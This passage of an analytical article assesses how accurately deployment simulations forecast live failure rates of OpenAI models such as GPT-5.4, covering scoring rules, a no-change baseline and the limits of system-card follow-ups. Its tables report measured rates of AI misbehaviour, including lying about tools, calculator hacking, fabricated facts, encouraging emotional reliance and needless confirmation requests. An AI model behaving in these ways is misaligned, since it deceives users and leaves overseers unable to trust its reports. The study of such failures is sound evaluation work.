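4. It compares the live rates with the forecasts.

The graders are frozen because a developer who could adjust them after seeing the traffic could make almost any forecast look accurate. But using the same graders for the forecast and the live traffic also hides their mistakes. If a grader misses half of all failures, the forecast and the live rate can agree at 5 in 100,000 when the true rate is 10 in 100,000. The check tests whether the simulated inputs and settings resembled the real ones, so the grader needs a separate test.

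To evaluate a forecast after release, Williams and colleagues check whether live traffic contains an important kind of failure that was missing from the list, whether each known failure became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rate was.

### Scoring a forecast

The multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and live rates divided by the smaller. For sexual content, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 92.1 failures per 100,000 turns and the live rate was 110.2, so the error is 110.2 / 92.1, or 1.2×. A forecast of 131.9 would have been too high by the same factor.

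A rate of zero would make the error infinite. Williams and colleagues therefore apply Jeffreys smoothing, which turns K failures in N turns into a rate of

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

If a simulation produces no failures in 200,000 turns, the predicted rate is set to 0.25 per 100,000. A live rate of 2 per 100,000 is then 8× the prediction. With no failures in 700,000 turns, the predicted rate is 0.07 per 100,000, and the same live rate is 28× the prediction. The error is scored as worse in the second case because the larger sample gives more confidence that the failure is very rare.

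The researchers use the multiplicative error for description, but it doesn't lend itself to statistical tests. For those they use the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the forecast is p and the live sample has K failures in N turns, the score is

−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)]

Apart from a constant, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count. Lower is better, and dividing by N gives a score per turn. Suppose graders find 10 failures in 100,000 live turns. The best possible forecast, 10 in 100,000, scores 102.1. Other forecasts do worse by these amounts:

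| Forecast per 100,000 | Multiplicative error | Score above the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 14.0 |
| 5 | 2× | 1.9 |
| 20 | 2× | 3.1 |
| 100 | 10× | 67.0 |

The log-likelihood penalises a tenfold overestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. Most people responsible for safety would prefer a heavier penalty for underestimates. Parulekar and Liu's score for rare outputs might suit them better, because it lets the evaluator choose how much heavier that penalty is.

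Common failures also dominate the log-likelihood. Forecasting half the true rate lowers the log-likelihood 30 times as much for a failure that happens 300 times in the sample as for one that happens 10 times. The average log-likelihood over many kinds of failure may therefore depend mostly on two or three of them.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure for GPT-5.4 by having it answer prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. They then graded live GPT-5.4 traffic from the second and third weeks after its release, for which they had about 700,000 conversations. The table gives half the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 turns. The last column shows the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had.

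| Failure | GPT-5.2 live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 live | Forecast error | Error if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
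| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× | 1.4× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |

Across all 20 failures, the median error was about 1.5×, and a provider could still use forecasts that accurate to plan how many incidents its staff must handle. But five forecasts were off by more than 2×, all of them too low, which the median alone doesn't show.

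The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across the 60 failure-release pairs, predicted and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with the WildChat correlation, much of this only reflects that some failures are common in every release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with live rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's earlier live rates.

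### Assuming that nothing changes

A forecaster can predict, without any simulation, that each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model. This previous-rate baseline takes almost no effort, and the main hypothesis of Williams and colleagues was that deployment simulation would outperform it.

The simulation had the better log-likelihood for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse than the other method's, with a p-value of 0.66. To calculate the p-value, the researchers took the 20 differences in score between the two methods and tried every combination of plus and minus signs, about a million in all. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. About two-thirds of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did.

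The result depends heavily on a few common failures. Leaving out fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead, while leaving out lying about tools, where it did best, would put it much further behind. The grader for fabricated facts is also prone to false alarms. Overall, the two methods seem about equally accurate for this release.

Williams and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-5.4 failed about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a prediction of "no change" was hard to beat. Their pipeline also had a fixed bias, which mattered most where the rates hardly changed. The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the "no change" prediction in 8 of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the other 9.

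The 8 out of 11 is encouraging but overstates the simulation's accuracy. The researchers chose the 11 categories by outcome, so the baseline is wrong by at least 1.5× in all of them by definition. Before release, a developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts. In eight categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by at least 1.5×. The simulation was closer than the baseline in four of those eight, and in three the rate moved in the opposite direction from the forecast.

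Still, the baseline never predicts a rise, so a developer deciding whether to release a model can't learn anything about that model from it. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But seven rates rose by roughly 1.5× or more, and this was the only one whose forecast was that far above the old live rate.

Comparing two simulations works better for this purpose because shared bias cancels out. The simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, an increase of 1.8×, while the live rate rose 2.2×. Across the three releases and all tracked categories, such comparisons correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes of at least 1.5×.

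A forecaster could also multiply the old live rate by the simulated change. For harassment, this raises the forecast from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the live rate of 63.4. But among the nine kinds of unsafe content with published figures for both simulations, the correction would have improved four forecasts, worsened four and left one the same. The bias evidently isn't stable enough for the correction to help consistently.

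### The filing and the later changes

Williams and colleagues filed their hypotheses, forecasts and scoring rules with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans. They date the first filing to 6 March 2026 and say it preceded the release. However, the forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* and OpenAI's system card both date the release to 5 March. The error matters little, because the period for measuring live traffic didn't begin until 12 March.

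A larger complication is that the researchers made the simulation more realistic after the release and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the live traffic already existed. They report that the update changed only the forecasts, not the categories, dates, hypotheses or tests, and that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. Outsiders have to trust that nobody looked earlier, because OpenAI held the data throughout. The table shows the new forecasts, which OpenAI didn't have when it decided to release GPT-5.4.

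After looking at the outcomes, the team found a copying mistake as well as the error in the predictions from curated prompts. The filing gave GPT-5.2's live rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the live rate for GPT-5.4 at 322.3, the mistake made "no change" look like a terrible forecast. Correcting it accounts for the whole change between the last two rows here:

| Version | Failures on which the simulation beat "no change" | p-value |
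|---|---|---|
| First filing, 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

None of the three versions supports the main hypothesis. The researchers deserve credit for publishing a correction that weakened the case for their own method. Readers can follow the correction only because the researchers kept the earlier versions.

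The forecasts that OpenAI published with the model on 5 March are a better guide to what it knew at the time. For sexual content, OpenAI forecast 99.9529% compliance, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs, which is less than half the live rate of 110.2. OpenAI had expected live rates to be lower than these forecasts, but the later study found them to be higher for 10 of the 11 kinds of unsafe content.

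Some of that gap may come from a change in measurement. The March card implies about 59 sexual-content violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, while the later study reports 88.7 for the same model's live traffic. That difference is too large to be due to chance in samples of about 200,000, so the samples or the graders probably differed. The forecast may therefore have risen from 47 to 92 partly because of this change, as well as because the simulation was more realistic.

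### Testing for failures that nobody listed

A forecast can be accurate for all 20 listed failures and still miss a harmful behaviour that isn't on the list. Williams and colleagues therefore also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in live traffic at or above a rate of about 2.9 in 100,000.

In 700,000 conversations, the audit's detection limit is 2.86 cases per 100,000, provided that the audit finds every new behaviour with at least ten cases. Dividing the accepted 5% risk of a miss among up to ten new behaviours leaves 0.5% for each. A behaviour that occurs 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the limit is 20 cases in 700,000 conversations.

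The audit found no new behaviour in GPT-5.4's live traffic, as predicted, but this is weaker evidence if detection was imperfect. If a pattern had to appear in 50 cases to be detected, the same calculation would give a threshold of 10 in 100,000, so the audit could have missed a behaviour three times as common as the published limit.

The only evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that this was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the three releases, so the audit probably had hundreds of examples to find. A more relevant test would remove a known failure from the list, leave exactly ten cases of it in a large sample, and check whether the audit finds it. Repeating this with different failures would give a detection rate to use in place of the assumption.

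The outcome also depends on what counts as new. The researchers used a written rubric to decide whether a behaviour belonged in an existing category. Under a broad rubric, calculator hacking might have counted as another way of lying about tools, and the prediction would have held. The test also covers only misaligned behaviour, so a new kind of unsafe content could appear without contradicting the prediction.

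### What later system cards checked

Williams and colleagues argued on a forum that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI's later system cards contain forecasts, but OpenAI has been slower to publish the scorecards.

By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had been live for more than two months, but OpenAI had not yet checked the forecasts it published in April against traffic because the simulation pipeline had changed. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks for future cards.

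Published rates give an idea of how much a change of pipeline might matter. In the GPT-5.4 study, graders found disallowed mental-health responses in 5.2 of every 100,000 live turns. In the July card, the simulated rate for GPT-5.5 was about 30 in 100,000. A reader can't tell whether GPT-5.5 was nearly six times worse than GPT-5.4 or OpenAI had changed what it measured.

Instead of a scorecard, OpenAI reported its replay of GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, with median errors of 1.2× for unsafe content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. These figures are useful, but they don't measure forecast error, because the replay used a known model and known prompts. A forecast can also be wrong because the prompts are new and because the simulation may distort the new model's behaviour in new ways.

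OpenAI also plotted the range that would contain about 90% of errors if the simulation were perfect, to show which of these errors chance could explain. This range is much wider for rare failures. If two samples each contain about 200 failures on average, chance alone will keep the error below 1.2× nine times out of ten. With about four failures in each, the limit is roughly 3×. An error of 2× therefore clearly indicates a fault in the simulation when the failure is common, but could easily be due to chance when it is very rare.

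OpenAI's next opportunity to compare the July chat forecasts with live traffic was the GPT-6 Astra card in September, when GPT-5.6 Sol had been live for almost two months. The card's deployment simulations forecast Astra's behaviour in coding work by OpenAI's own staff. Neither those results nor the card's tests of chat replies include the comparison. OpenAI does report that models reasoned about grading and oversight almost equally often in simulated and real coding traffic, which suggests the simulation is realistic but doesn't show how accurate any earlier forecast was.

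The GPT-5.4 study is the only one in these documents that compares live rates with chat forecasts made without seeing the outcomes. The closest thing to a follow-up is the monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol's coding work inside OpenAI, which was consistent with the rise in serious misbehaviour seen in simulation. That monitoring checked only a relative change, and the live rates are unpublished.

Critics outside OpenAI have said little about the scoring. Their objections mostly concern what the forecasts leave out:

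- *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which it considers probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, without a system card. The forecasts cover only GPT-5.4 Thinking, so nobody outside OpenAI has a predicted rate for Pro to check.
- thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, describes the card's tests of deception on ordinary ChatGPT prompts as covering "fully mundane alignment concerns". This is fair, and a perfect score on such forecasts would say little about rare, catastrophic behaviour.
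- A critical review of the September card, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that OpenAI draws unjustified conclusions about the model's alignment. Its objections are to the interpretation of the evidence in general, not to the forecasting method.

The previous-rate result seems a more serious challenge to the method than any of these, and it comes from the researchers themselves.

### What to publish with a failure rate

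A reader can check a published rate only if the developer supplies enough detail to repeat the measurement, or at least the arithmetic. The GPT-5.4 study includes more of this detail than most evaluations do, but some is missing.

| What a reader needs | What the GPT-5.4 study gives |
|---|---|
| The number of failures and turns behind each rate | Rates, rounded sample sizes and charts with error bars |
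| The product, users, dates, exclusions and unit | All of these |
| The source of the prompts and how the developer sampled them | Both, with dates |
| The system prompt, decoding settings, tools and filters | A general description of a production-like environment |
| The grader's instructions, model and error rates | The grading model and a short definition of each failure |
| The date of each forecast and every later change | Both filings and both corrections |
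| The scoring rule and a simple baseline, chosen in advance | Both |
| The live result for every forecast | All 20 |
| How many cases the audit needs to notice a new failure | An assumption of ten |

Of the missing information, the raw counts would be the easiest to supply. A forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism represents only two or three failures in a sample of about 200,000. With the counts, a reader could work out how much the rates might vary by chance and rerun the statistical tests.

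Grader error rates matter more when a reader wants to know how often the model actually fails, because comparing the predicted rate with the rate in live traffic can't reveal a grading mistake that affects both. A developer could publish the results of human checks on a sample of flagged and unflagged replies without releasing any conversations.

A developer should also announce when it will publish the live results, so that readers notice if they don't appear. A developer that expects to change its pipeline before then can save the simulated replies behind each forecast, if its privacy rules allow it. It can then run the same grader, old or new, on both the saved replies and the live traffic. If OpenAI had kept its simulated replies from April, it could have scored its GPT-5.5 forecasts this way in July, even though it was using a new simulation by then.
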